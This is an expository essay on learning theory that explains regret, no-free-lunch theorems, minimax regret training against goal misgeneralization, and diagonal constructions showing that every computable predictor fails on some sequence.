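# Does every learned agent fail in some environment?

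## Agents, environments and what counts as failure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Such programs play board games, control robots and find their way through simulated mazes. Learning theorists have long asked whether any such program, or agent, could do well in every environment, and have often concluded that every agent fails in some environment if the class of environments is large enough. Several versions of this claim have been proved, but it is false for some classes of environments, and versions that sound alike can have quite different implications. Whether a version is true, and what it implies, depends largely on how it defines an agent, an environment and failure.

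### Agents, environments and classes

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines agents and environments very generally. In each round, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. An *agent* (also called a *policy*) is a rule π that maps every possible history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An *environment* is a rule μ that maps every history, together with the agent's latest action, to probabilities over the next observation and reward. The environment may be only partly visible to the agent, may depend on events long past, and may have no way back to an earlier situation.

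Many theorems hold only for a restricted set of environments. In *General agents contain world models*, for example, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current state, and that every state can be reached from every other. Such assumptions define the *environment class* M, the set of environments that a claim of success or failure covers. M might contain every maze of a given size, or every environment that a computer could simulate. A *distribution over the class* gives each environment μ a probability w(μ), which may represent how often a simulator produces μ or how plausible a designer finds it. An agent can do very well under one distribution and very badly under another, even when both are over the same class.

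### Failure relative to what was possible

A low score alone does not show that an agent has failed, because if no action earns any reward in an environment, every agent scores zero there. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) addresses a practical form of this problem in generating training mazes. A generator trained to minimise the agent's reward tends to wall off the goal, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn. Dennis and colleagues instead trained the generator to maximise *regret*, which is the reward that the best policy for an environment would have earned there minus what the agent earned. A sealed maze has zero regret because even the best policy earns nothing in it. In practice, they estimated regret by training a second agent in the same mazes and subtracting the first agent's score from the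 second's.

In symbols, let V(π, μ) be the total reward that π can expect over T rounds in μ. Then

R(π, μ) = (max over π′ of V(π′, μ)) − V(π, μ)

is the regret of π in μ, and the *worst-case regret* of π over the class is

W(π) = max over μ in M of R(π, μ).

(For an infinite class, "max" means the least upper bound.) *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, calls an agent *minimax optimal* if it makes W as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues trace the rule of minimizing W to the statistician Leonard Savage, and an older rule, making the lowest reward as high as possible, to Abraham Wald. If the class contains even one sealed maze, every agent's lowest reward is zero, so Wald's rule ranks all agents equal, but the maze does not change how Savage's rule ranks them.

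Some papers compare the agent with the best policy by a ratio rather than a difference. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines skill as the agent's reward divided by the best attainable reward, and so has to assume that positive reward is attainable in every environment. Richens and colleagues use a failure rate δ, which requires the agent to achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the probability that an optimal agent would. The choice between ratio and difference can matter, because if the best policy earns 0.01 in total and the agent earns nothing, the regret is a negligible 0.01 but the skill is zero.

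The comparison with π′ calls for some caution, because π′ is the best policy for μ and only someone who already knows μ could pick it. Leike and colleagues call it the "best informed policy". The agent usually doesn't know μ. Large regret in μ therefore shows that some policy would have done well there, but not that an agent ignorant of μ could have avoided such a loss across the whole class.

### Two doors

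In a simple example, an agent chooses one of two doors in each of T rounds. One door gives a reward of 1 each round and the other gives 0. The good door is on the left in the environment Left-pays and on the right in Right-pays. The class contains only these two environments.

Suppose first that the agent may choose again every round. A sensible agent tries a door, stays if it gives a reward and otherwise switches permanently. The best policy earns T in either environment, and this agent earns at least T − 1. Its worst-case regret is therefore at most 1 for any T, and its regret per round is at most 1/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Theorists call a class of environments *learnable* when a single agent's regret grows more slowly than T ("sublinearly") in every environment in the class.

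Now make the first choice final. The agent's whole behaviour comes down to one number, the probability p that it goes left. In Right-pays the best policy earns T and the agent can expect (1 − p)T, so its regret is pT. In Left-pays its regret is (1 − p)T. Hence

W(π) = T × max(p, 1 − p) ≥ T/2,

because p and 1 − p add up to 1 and the larger of them cannot be below one half. A coin flip achieves T/2. An agent that always goes left loses the full T in Right-pays. The T/2 is of course an expectation: on any actual run the coin-flipper earns either everything or nothing.

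*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents this example as a choice between heaven and hell and credits it to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a variant in which the agent must repeat the good action every round, and a single use of the bad one ends all reward. Kosoy concludes that sublinear regret is impossible "even for a finite class of environments" without further assumptions.

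Every agent can be bound to fail in at least one environment from a class of only two, and a class's difficulty doesn't depend on its size alone. If the same one of a thousand doors always gives a reward and the agent can choose again every round, an agent that tries the doors in turn misses at most 999 rewards. Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret for one agent in countably infinite classes, provided that the true environment allows recovery from mistakes and the agent discounts future reward suitably.

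The door example also shows a limit of a theorem by Dennis and colleagues. Suppose that outcomes divide into successes and failures, with a gap between the two groups wider than the spread within either. Then minimising worst-case regret yields a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that a single policy can do so. No such policy exists when the first choice of door is final, because no policy is certain to succeed in both environments, even though success is possible in each.

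### Five claims that sound alike

Statements about failing environments slide easily into one another. These five are worth separating:

- For every agent, M contains an environment in which that agent has high regret.
- M contains one environment in which every agent has high regret.
- Most environments in M give a particular agent high regret.
- Somebody can exhibit an environment that gives a particular agent high regret.
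- The agent will meet such an environment in use.

The doors with a final choice support the claim that each agent has some bad environment. No single environment is bad for all agents when regret is the measure, because each environment has a best policy, whose regret there is zero. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes a textbook formulation by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David that puts the quantifiers in the right order: "every learner has tasks on which it fails while other learners succeed".

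To say that an agent fails in *most* environments, we need a way of counting them. The always-left agent fails in one of the two environments, which is half of them by a simple count, but in only 1 per cent of cases if the distribution gives Right-pays a probability of 0.01. Belot calls results that depend on such a choice "measure-relative" and looks for absolute ones, about agents that predict the next bit of an infinite binary sequence. If success means getting every bit right from some point on, each method succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. If success means only that mistakes become vanishingly rare, both sets are uncountable, so Belot turns to topology, where the successes form a *meagre* set, a standard sense of "negligible". Both results are far stronger than showing that each method fails on at least one sequence. Belot also distinguishes them from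 the claim that no method dominates all its rivals, which concerns the choice between methods and not how often they fail.

A proof that something exists does not always provide an example. The comparison of countable with uncountable establishes that bad sequences exist but does not by itself identify any. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whom Belot also quotes, does construct examples. For any learning machine, he builds a regularity that the machine cannot extrapolate, but doing so requires knowledge of the machine. With the doors, likewise, somebody who knows that p is above one half can name Right-pays as the worse environment, but without knowing p they can only guess.

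Whether the agent will meet an environment in which it fails depends on the distribution of environments in use, so no theorem about the class M alone can settle it.

### Average case and worst case

An average-case guarantee puts a limit on expected regret under some distribution,

A(π) = sum over μ in M of w(μ) × R(π, μ),

a quantity for which *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) uses the name Bayesian regret. A worst-case guarantee puts a limit on W(π). The two can rank agents in opposite orders. Keep the first choice of door final and let Left-pays have probability 0.99:

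| Agent | Regret in Left-pays | Regret in Right-pays | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | T | 0.01T | T |
| Coin flip | T/2 | T/2 | T/2 | T/2 |

On average the always-left agent does fifty times better than the coin-flipper, and in the worst case it does twice as badly.

A bound on average regret also gives a bound for each environment, but a looser one. Regret is never negative, so A(π) is at least w(μ) × R(π, μ) for each μ, and therefore R(π, μ) is at most A(π)/w(μ). With N equally likely environments, the bound for each is N times the average regret, as Kosoy notes for a bound of this type. For the always-left agent in Right-pays, the bound is 0.01T/0.01 = T, which is exactly what the agent loses. An average-case guarantee therefore gives almost no assurance about an environment that has almost no weight in the distribution.

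Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of this for trained policies. In their running example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well in training as "go to the cheese". Let α be the share of training mazes where a policy perfect at reaching the corner can lose more than C of the achievable return (returns lie between 0 and 1), and let β be the share of such mazes in deployment. If training guarantees only that a policy's average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, then some policy meets that guarantee but falls short by more than βC in deployment. With α and ε at 0.01, β at 1 and C at 0.5, a policy could pass training and then lose more than half of the maximum conceivable return.

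The claim is that a bad policy exists, not that training will produce it. The same paper also gives some experimental evidence about training. In simple grid worlds, the standard method of training on randomly drawn levels did produce agents that pursued the wrong goal.

A worst-case standard removes the problem if the agent can observe which environment it is in and training finds a good enough policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return under every distribution over the same mazes. Their mouse observes which maze it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in all of them. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in each maze, and so in any mixture of mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than the standard one but did not always find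 such a policy. At the final doors, the agent cannot observe which environment it is in. The smallest worst-case regret there is T/2, so even a policy that reaches this minimum has regret of T/2 in some environment.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that training against a regret-maximising generator stalls once the agent reaches the minimax regret bound. The generator then produces only levels where regret can't be reduced further, and the agent stops improving on the rest. If the final doors are in the same class as a hundred ordinary mazes, an agent that flips a coin at the doors can lose up to T/2 in every maze and still be minimax optimal.

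### Fixed policies and agents that go on learning

The definition of an agent as a rule over histories covers both a policy that has finished training and responds only to the present situation, and an agent that goes on learning in use. Formally, both are fixed rules. Richens and colleagues note that a policy that looks only at the current state is a special case of one that takes in the whole history. The agent that tries a door and switches is a learner even though its program never changes, because its later actions depend on the rewards from its earlier ones. A neural network with frozen weights can be a learner in the same sense if its input includes enough of the history.

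The difference affects how easily an environment can defeat the agent. A policy that always goes left loses T in Right-pays even if it can choose again each round, because it never switches. The agent that switches fails only if the environment makes its first mistake permanent, keeps changing, or has more doors than there are rounds to try them.

Results about agents that are trained before they are tested do not necessarily hold for agents that learn in use, or vice versa. Dennis and colleagues train a policy and then test it in mazes it has never seen. Leike and colleagues consider a single unbroken run in which the agent learns only in use and every mistake counts. Their agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random from those that are still plausible given its history, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again.

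Whether a learner counts as failing also depends on when we start measuring its regret. One could ignore early mistakes and require only that the agent eventually act as well as it can from its current state. Leike and colleagues use a standard of this kind in their main theorem, but warn against reading too much into it. Once an agent is in a *trap*, a state from which it can never regain the lost reward, all actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. An agent stuck permanently behind the wrong door has a regret of T if we count from the first round, but zero if we count from the second.

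## No-free-lunch theorems that average over all problems

An agent at the final doors fails because it has to act before it has learned anything. In the best-known theorems about failing learners, the learner sees data first but still fails, because the data fit too many different continuations. A *no-free-lunch theorem* states that no learner does best, or does well, on every problem in a stated class. Many of these theorems concern supervised learning, in which a program sees some inputs with their correct labels and then has to label others. The environment is then the rule that labels each input. If that rule has no noise, the learner's regret is the share of labels it gets wrong, since a policy that already knew the rule would make no errors.

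### Four inputs, two of them seen

Take four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and suppose that each has the label 0 or 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. A learner sees the correct labels of 00 and 01 and has to guess the other two. If both labels it sees are 0, four labellings remain possible:

| True labels of 10 and 11 | Errors if the learner guesses 0, 0 | Errors if it guesses 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
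| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The mixed guesses do no better. Whatever labels the learner saw, any guess gets both unseen inputs right in one of the four remaining labellings, one right in two of them and neither right in one. Over all 16 labellings, every deterministic learner therefore gets both right in 4 cases, one right in 8 and neither right in 4. If the 16 labellings have equal weight, every learner's average error on the unseen inputs is 1/2, the same as for flipping a coin.

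*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version in which the data arrive one at a time. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how it was on previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules, including one that expects the pattern so far to continue, one that expects it to break, and one that always predicts "tasty". Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

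### Wolpert's theorem and its extension to search

The general result comes from Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Suppose that there are m possible inputs and that the learner A sees n examples, with n smaller than m. Its *off-training-set error* is the probability that it mislabels an input that was not among the examples. With two labels and a uniform distribution over all the ways in which labels could depend on inputs,

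E[off-training-set error of A] = 1/2 for every learner A.

When the labels are noisy, the theorems average uniformly over probability distributions instead of fixed labellings. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, represents each learner's performance as a curve over all possible distributions. The curves have different shapes, but the area under each is the same.

Wolpert's best-known illustration compares cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation". Both procedures hold back some of the data and test several learning methods on it, but cross-validation keeps the method with the fewest errors, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most. Loosely speaking, as Wolpert puts it, anti-cross-validation has the lower error outside the training set on as many targets as cross-validation does.

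The result depends on leaving out the inputs that the learner has already seen. In the four-input example, a learner that remembers the two labels it saw has an average error of 1/4 over all four inputs, and a learner that contradicts them has an average error of 3/4. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most of learning theory counts seen inputs. But when new inputs rarely repeat old ones, counting the seen inputs changes the error very little, so all learners still have nearly the same average error.

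The theorem also depends on the scoring rule. It holds when all wrong labels are penalized equally, but Wolpert notes that under quadratic loss some learners do better than others even on a uniform average. Suppose a learner may answer with any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the square of the distance from a true label of 0 or 1. A learner that answers only 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. One that always answers 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 every time, so it does better, but it does so without using its data.

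Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for programs that search for the highest or lowest value of a function. The function f gives each point in a finite set X one of finitely many values. An algorithm looks at a point, learns its value and uses everything it has seen to choose the next point, never returning to an old one. Let P(d | f, k, a) be the probability that algorithm a sees the sequence of values d in its first k looks at f. For any two algorithms a and b and any sequence d,

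sum over all f of P(d | f, k, a) = sum over all f of P(d | f, k, b).

When all functions are weighted equally, the values at different points are independent, so the values already seen give no information about the next. For example, there are 8 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, and any deterministic algorithm that looks at two of the points sees each of the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 on exactly two of those functions. Any score that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for every algorithm. An algorithm that moves toward higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves toward lower values. Wolpert and Macready also prove a version for functions that change during the search, averaging over all the ways they could change.

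Two algorithms with the same average performance can still perform differently on individual functions. One might beat the other widely on a few functions and lose to it narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready called such differences "head-to-head" minimax distinctions and said that very little was known about them.

### How an average yields one bad problem

No weighting over problems appears in the theorem that Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, states for finite samples. Let X be a set of 2m possible inputs, with 2m greater than 4, and let A be any algorithm that turns a sample of m labelled examples into a rule for labelling all of X. Then there exist a concept C, which gives every input a fixed label of 0 or 1, and a distribution D over inputs, such that

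P(error of A ≥ 1/10) ≥ 1/10

when the examples come from D and their labels from C. The problem contains no noise, and somebody who knew C would make no errors.

The proof uses a uniform average over concepts and then discards it:

1. Let D be uniform over the 2m inputs, and choose C at random by flipping a fair coin for each input's label. Draw m examples for training and then one more input as a test.
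2. The examples cover at most m of the 2m inputs, so the test input is new with probability at least 1/2.
3. If it is new, its label is a coin flip about which A has no information, and A gets it wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over concepts, samples and test inputs, A's error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
4. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. There must be at least one concept on which A's expected error is 1/4 or more. Let C be that concept from now on.
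5. Let p be the probability that A's error on C is at least 1/10. Since an error rate never exceeds 1, the expected error is at most p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/10. This can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/6, which is more than the 1/10 that the theorem requires.

The fourth step turns a statement about all concepts together into a statement about one. Mathematicians call this the probabilistic method. As Hazan notes, it shows that a bad concept exists but doesn't construct one.

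The constants are modest because there are only 2m inputs. With 100m inputs, the test input is new with probability at least 0.99, and some concept gives A an expected error of at least 0.495. Hazan leaves as an exercise the general version, in which the expected error gets arbitrarily close to 1/2.

The bad concept depends on the learner. A learner that ignores its data and always answers with C makes no errors on C, but it has other bad concepts. The theorem therefore supports the claim that, for every agent, the class contains an environment where that agent has high regret. It does not establish how common such environments are or whether the agent will meet one.

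### Results that need a weighting and results that do not

In Belot's terms, the theorems of Wolpert and of Wolpert and Macready are measure-relative. The finite-sample theorem is absolute because its conclusion does not depend on a weighting, although its proof uses one.

In the example with four inputs, suppose the labelling in which every label is 0 has weight 0.9 and the other 15 labellings share the remaining 0.1 equally. A learner that always guesses 0 now has an average error of about 5 per cent on the unseen inputs, and one that always guesses 1 has about 95 per cent, so they no longer tie. Yet each still has labellings on which it gets both unseen inputs wrong, because changing the weights doesn't remove any labelling from the class.

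Weighting all problems equally guarantees the tie, but some unequal weightings also produce it. In optimisation, all algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if rearranging a function's values among its points never changes its probability. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) credits this result to Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint. For example, five points in a row with the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 form a small hill. The condition requires all 30 possible orders of these values to be equally probable, including irregular ones such as 2, 1, 1, 3, 2. If neighbouring points tend to have similar values, as they do on most physical landscapes, the condition fails and some algorithm has an advantage on some measure.

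### Do the theorems make general intelligence impossible?

AISafety.info, a website with introductory articles on AI safety, describes an argument from these theorems against the possibility of fully general intelligence. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, no learner does better than chance.
2. A general intelligence would have to do better than chance on that average.
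3. Therefore no general intelligence is possible.
4. Therefore worries about artificial general intelligence are overblown.

The claim about averages is a theorem, provided that errors are counted the way Wolpert's result requires, and the impossibility follows if one accepts the definition of general intelligence. The definition is the weak point because, as AISafety.info replies, a general intelligence need only perform well in our universe, which has a great deal of structure. Its success here can be offset by failure in universes without that structure, which nobody will ever ask it to predict.

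The uniform weighting describes a world where nothing can be learned. A learner that knows all labellings are equally likely should still give 10 an even chance of either label after seeing the label 0 on 00 and 01. Even a million examples labelled 0 would leave the label of a new input just as uncertain. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the uniform distribution an unmotivated assumption, and argue that it can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

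Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to near-certainty that there is no pattern to find, so it is not a neutral expression of ignorance. If there are 200 inputs with two possible labels each, and a learner has seen the labels of 100, any method it uses will label more than 70 of the other 100 correctly on fewer than 2 in every 100,000 labellings. Someone who assigns equal weights must therefore be almost certain that any given method of prediction will fail.

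The theorem is also no reason to think that AI can't surpass people. It applies to human brains too, so people do no better than chance when all problems are weighted equally, yet they have done science and built machines. An artificial system could do all of this better than people even though both would score 1/2 on average over all conceivable problems.

Wolpert and Macready considered the objection that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and accepted that they are not. Their answer was that structure helps only if the algorithm matches it. If P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f, an algorithm's chance of a good result is

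sum over all f of P(good result | f, a) × P(f),

which is large when the algorithm does well on the functions that are likely to come up. Years of research on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced algorithms that match the routes of interest to researchers. The bare fact that P is not uniform gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another, and Wolpert and Macready add that the tie returns if one averages over all possible distributions P.

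That last average reintroduces the uniform assumption at a higher level, so the same reply applies to it. But the point about matching still holds. Without assuming something about the world, nobody can prove that a method that has worked so far will keep working. This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a description of the theorems as "a radicalized version" of Hume's scepticism. Whether a particular machine will in fact do well is a separate question that depends on the machine and the world it is in.

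### Learners that take a model as input

If all learners perform equally well on average over all problems, it seems odd that learning theory can give reasons to prefer some of them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this puzzle to a conception of learners as functions of data alone. Any such function has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to extend the data in some ways and not others, and the theorems show that no bias suits every problem. But many standard methods also take a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. The model contains the user's assumptions about the problem, and one can judge the method by how well it does given those assumptions.

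Suppose the model contains only two rules for the four inputs, "the label is the first digit" and "the label is the opposite of the first digit". The learner again sees the label 0 on 00 and 01. *Empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the data, picks the first digit and labels 10 and 11 with 1. A perverse method that picks the rule with the most errors labels them with 0. If the true labelling is in the model, empirical risk minimisation gets every label right and the perverse method gets every label wrong. Over all 16 labellings, the two methods still have the same average accuracy on the unseen inputs, so only the comparison within the model gives a reason to choose between them.

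Hazan states the general guarantee for finite models. Given enough examples, an algorithm can come within any chosen margin of the error of the best rule in the model, with any chosen probability short of certainty. The number of examples it needs depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. (For infinite models, the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of rules is, replaces the logarithm.) For a thousand rules, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, however many inputs there are. For the set of all labellings of 2m inputs, it is 2m, the size of the whole domain. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the finite-sample theorem, where the learner sees only m examples.

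The strength of this justification depends on the quality of the model. If every rule in the model is wrong half the time, the learner is guaranteed only an error close to one half.

### Weighting problems by simplicity

A model excludes some problems outright, but one can instead keep every problem in the class and give simpler ones more weight. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The *universal distribution* gives f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight. Running coin flips as a program on a general-purpose computer produces the same distribution, up to a constant factor. Everitt and colleagues argue that the universal distribution suits a world whose functions come from some unknown computation, whereas a uniform distribution puts the vast majority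 of its weight on functions with hardly any pattern.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that neural networks and real-world data both tend toward low complexity. They found that language models, even with random weights, tend to generate simple sequences. They also used trained networks to compress the labels of data sets, which gives an upper limit on the labels' complexity. Networks designed for images could do this even for unrelated kinds of data. This shared tendency would explain how one type of learner can do well on many practical problems, although the class of all problems still includes the complicated ones.

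Under the universal distribution, unlike the uniform one, search algorithms do not all perform equally well on average. Everitt and colleagues compare two functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. In the first function, that point is the first in the search space, which a program of fixed length can specify however large the space is. In the second, it is a point with no short description. A space of about a million points must contain one that takes at least 19 bits to specify. The two functions are rearrangements of each other, so equal average performance would require them to have the same probability, but in a large enough space they do not. Everitt and colleagues also prove that algorithms differ in the expected number of looks before finding the maximum, a measure practitioners often care about.

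The advantage is limited, however. If a function is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, and all positions of the 1 are equally likely, any algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 looks on average to find it, where |X| is the number of points. These "needle-in-a-haystack" functions are hard to search but simple to describe, so the universal distribution gives them a total probability that does not vanish as |X| grows. The expected number of looks therefore grows in proportion to |X| for every algorithm, even one that no computer could run. A good algorithm can beat a poor one only by a constant factor, though that factor may be large.

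Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for computable algorithms by a more general route. Given an algorithm's code, a short program can simulate the algorithm on every possible function and output one on which it does as badly as possible. This function's complexity is therefore at most the length of the algorithm's code plus a constant. Under a preference for simplicity, its probability cannot fall below a fixed level, however large the space. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, that level is of the order of 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), and Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of such a number. A preference for simplicity can thus make an algorithm's worst problem extremely improbable, but it cannot rule the problem out.

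## Building a sequence that defeats a given predictor

The finite-sample theorem shows that every learner has a bad concept, but its proof does not identify one. If the learner is a deterministic program that we can run, a short procedure called a *diagonal construction* uses the learner's own outputs to build a problem that it gets wrong. The procedure is easiest to follow for programs that see a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and guess each bit before it appears.

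### The opposite of every guess

To defeat a predictor p, start with an empty record. Run p on the record and add the opposite of the bit it predicts. Repeat with the longer record until the sequence is as long as needed.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
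| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The counts of 0s and 1s are equal again after every second bit, so the pattern repeats. The sequence is 101010…, and the majority-vote predictor gets every bit wrong. A policy that predicts 101010… makes no errors, so the predictor's regret after T bits is T, the largest possible.

The sequence 101010… is easy to predict. A predictor that guesses 1 first, and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, predicts it perfectly. But the same construction defeats this second predictor by producing 000000…, which the majority-vote predictor gets entirely right.

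A deterministic predictor always makes the same guesses for the same bits, so someone with a copy of it can write the whole defeating sequence in advance. The bad environment is then a fixed sequence that does not have to react to the predictor as it runs, but finding it by this method requires access to the predictor.

### Always a better machine, never a best one

Putnam aimed his version of the argument at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to develop a formal logic of induction. As reconstructed in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of prediction. The method should eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both conditions, because a program that runs a computable method and outputs the opposite of each prediction generates a pattern that the method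 never detects.

Putnam also noted that for every learning machine there is another that learns everything the first one learns and more. Belot gives a simple way to build one. The new machine follows one predictor until it makes an error, then a second until that one makes an error, then returns to the first, and so on. If either predictor would eventually stop making errors on a sequence, so does the combination, because it never switches away from a predictor that has stopped making errors.

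Combining the majority-vote predictor with its rival gives a machine that makes no errors on 000000… and only one on 101010…. This machine still fails on 11001100…, but it could be extended in the same way to learn that sequence too. Every machine has a successor that learns strictly more sequences, so no machine is the best.

### Powerful predictors have to be complex

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), asks how much a computable predictor can achieve with unlimited time, memory and data. In his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it. Every computable sequence has some predictor that learns it, since a program that generates the sequence can also predict it. But no computable predictor learns them all, because each one is wrong at every step of its own diagonal sequence.

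That sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs only the predictor's code and a few instructions for reversing the guesses. If K again stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

K(diagonal sequence of p) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on p.

This puts a lower limit on the complexity of powerful predictors. Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It does not learn its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. By the inequality above, K(p) must then be greater than n − c. A short program therefore can't learn all sequences up to a high complexity, though it can learn some very complex ones. For example, "always guess 0" eventually succeeds on a million random bits followed by zeros forever. Legg also shows that a predictor of complexity only slightly above n can learn all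 sequences of complexity up to n, so the limit is nearly exact.

His last theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. For each n, infinitely many statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n" are true, but a consistent formal system, such as the usual axioms of mathematics, can prove none of them once n is large enough. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in the system until it finds a proof of one such statement for a given n, and then outputs p. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus a description of n, which takes a few dozen bits when n is a million. But any p that satisfies the statement has a complexity of about a million bits, so a much shorter program cannot output it. The search must therefore fail, so no proof exists. For reasonable choices of formal system and computer, Legg puts this limit at an n of the order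 of 1,000.

A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of ordinary text, so the threshold is low for real software. However, the unprovable statements are about *every* sequence up to that complexity, and Legg traces the difficulty to sequences that are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. It tries all programs of length up to n, runs each for 2^(n+1) steps, and follows the first one that fits the bits seen so far. Its own diagonal sequence takes too long to compute to belong to this class. The predictor is unusable in practice, because by the hundredth bit it may need more than 10^60 steps for a single guess.

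Legg extends these conclusions to computable reinforcement learners, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. Any sequence prediction problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem if the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches the next bit of the sequence.

### How rare success is

Belot's theorems show that each predictor fails on many infinite binary sequences, not just one. Under the strict standard, which requires every bit to be right from some point on, a predictor can succeed on only countably many sequences. Each finite string of opening bits has exactly one continuation that matches all the predictor's later guesses, and there are only countably many finite strings.

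Under the weaker standard, which requires only that the fraction of wrong guesses approach zero, a predictor can succeed on uncountably many sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 1 succeeds on every sequence whose bits are all 1 except possibly the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on.

Belot's result that these successes still form a meagre set is easiest to explain with a game. Two players write an infinite sequence by taking turns adding blocks of bits, each of any finite length. The first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a given set, and the second wins if it does not. The set is *meagre* if the second player has a strategy that always wins.

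If the set consists of the sequences on which a predictor succeeds under the weaker standard, the second player can win with the diagonal construction. When the record is L bits long at the start of the second player's turn, the player adds L more bits, each the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor has then been wrong on at least half of all the bits so far. This is true after each of the second player's turns, so the share of errors can't shrink to zero, whatever the first player does in between.

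A meagre set can have high probability. If a distribution gives all its weight to 111111…, the predictor that always guesses 1 succeeds with probability 1, even though it succeeds only on a meagre set of sequences. The theorem doesn't refer to any distribution, so it doesn't give a probability of failure.

If sequences and predictors must both be computable, a predictor's successes and failures are more evenly matched. There are only countably many computable sequences, so successes and failures are equally numerous, and Belot shows that the two sets are also alike topologically. But failures are still typical under a version of meagreness that takes computability into account. Belot also quotes the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, who remark that the sequences a machine can extrapolate are essentially "the ones that can be computed rapidly". This agrees with Legg's diagnosis that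 the sequences that are hard to predict are those that are slow to compute.

### What randomising changes

The construction relies on knowing the predictor's next guess. A predictor that flips a fair coin for each guess will be wrong on half the bits of any fixed sequence, on average, so its worst-case expected regret is T/2 instead of T. No predictor can do better. As Legg points out, someone who can simulate a randomised predictor can estimate how likely it is to guess each bit and choose the less likely one, so the predictor's chance of being right is never appreciably more than one half. Randomising halves the worst case, as at the final doors, but the coin-flipper also gets half the bits wrong on 000000….

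Randomising makes a greater difference to probability forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if rain falls on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, and similarly for every other forecast. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that any deterministic forecasting rule is miscalibrated on some sequence. In one such sequence, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, so it rains on every day with a forecast of 40 per cent and on no day with a forecast of 60 per cent.

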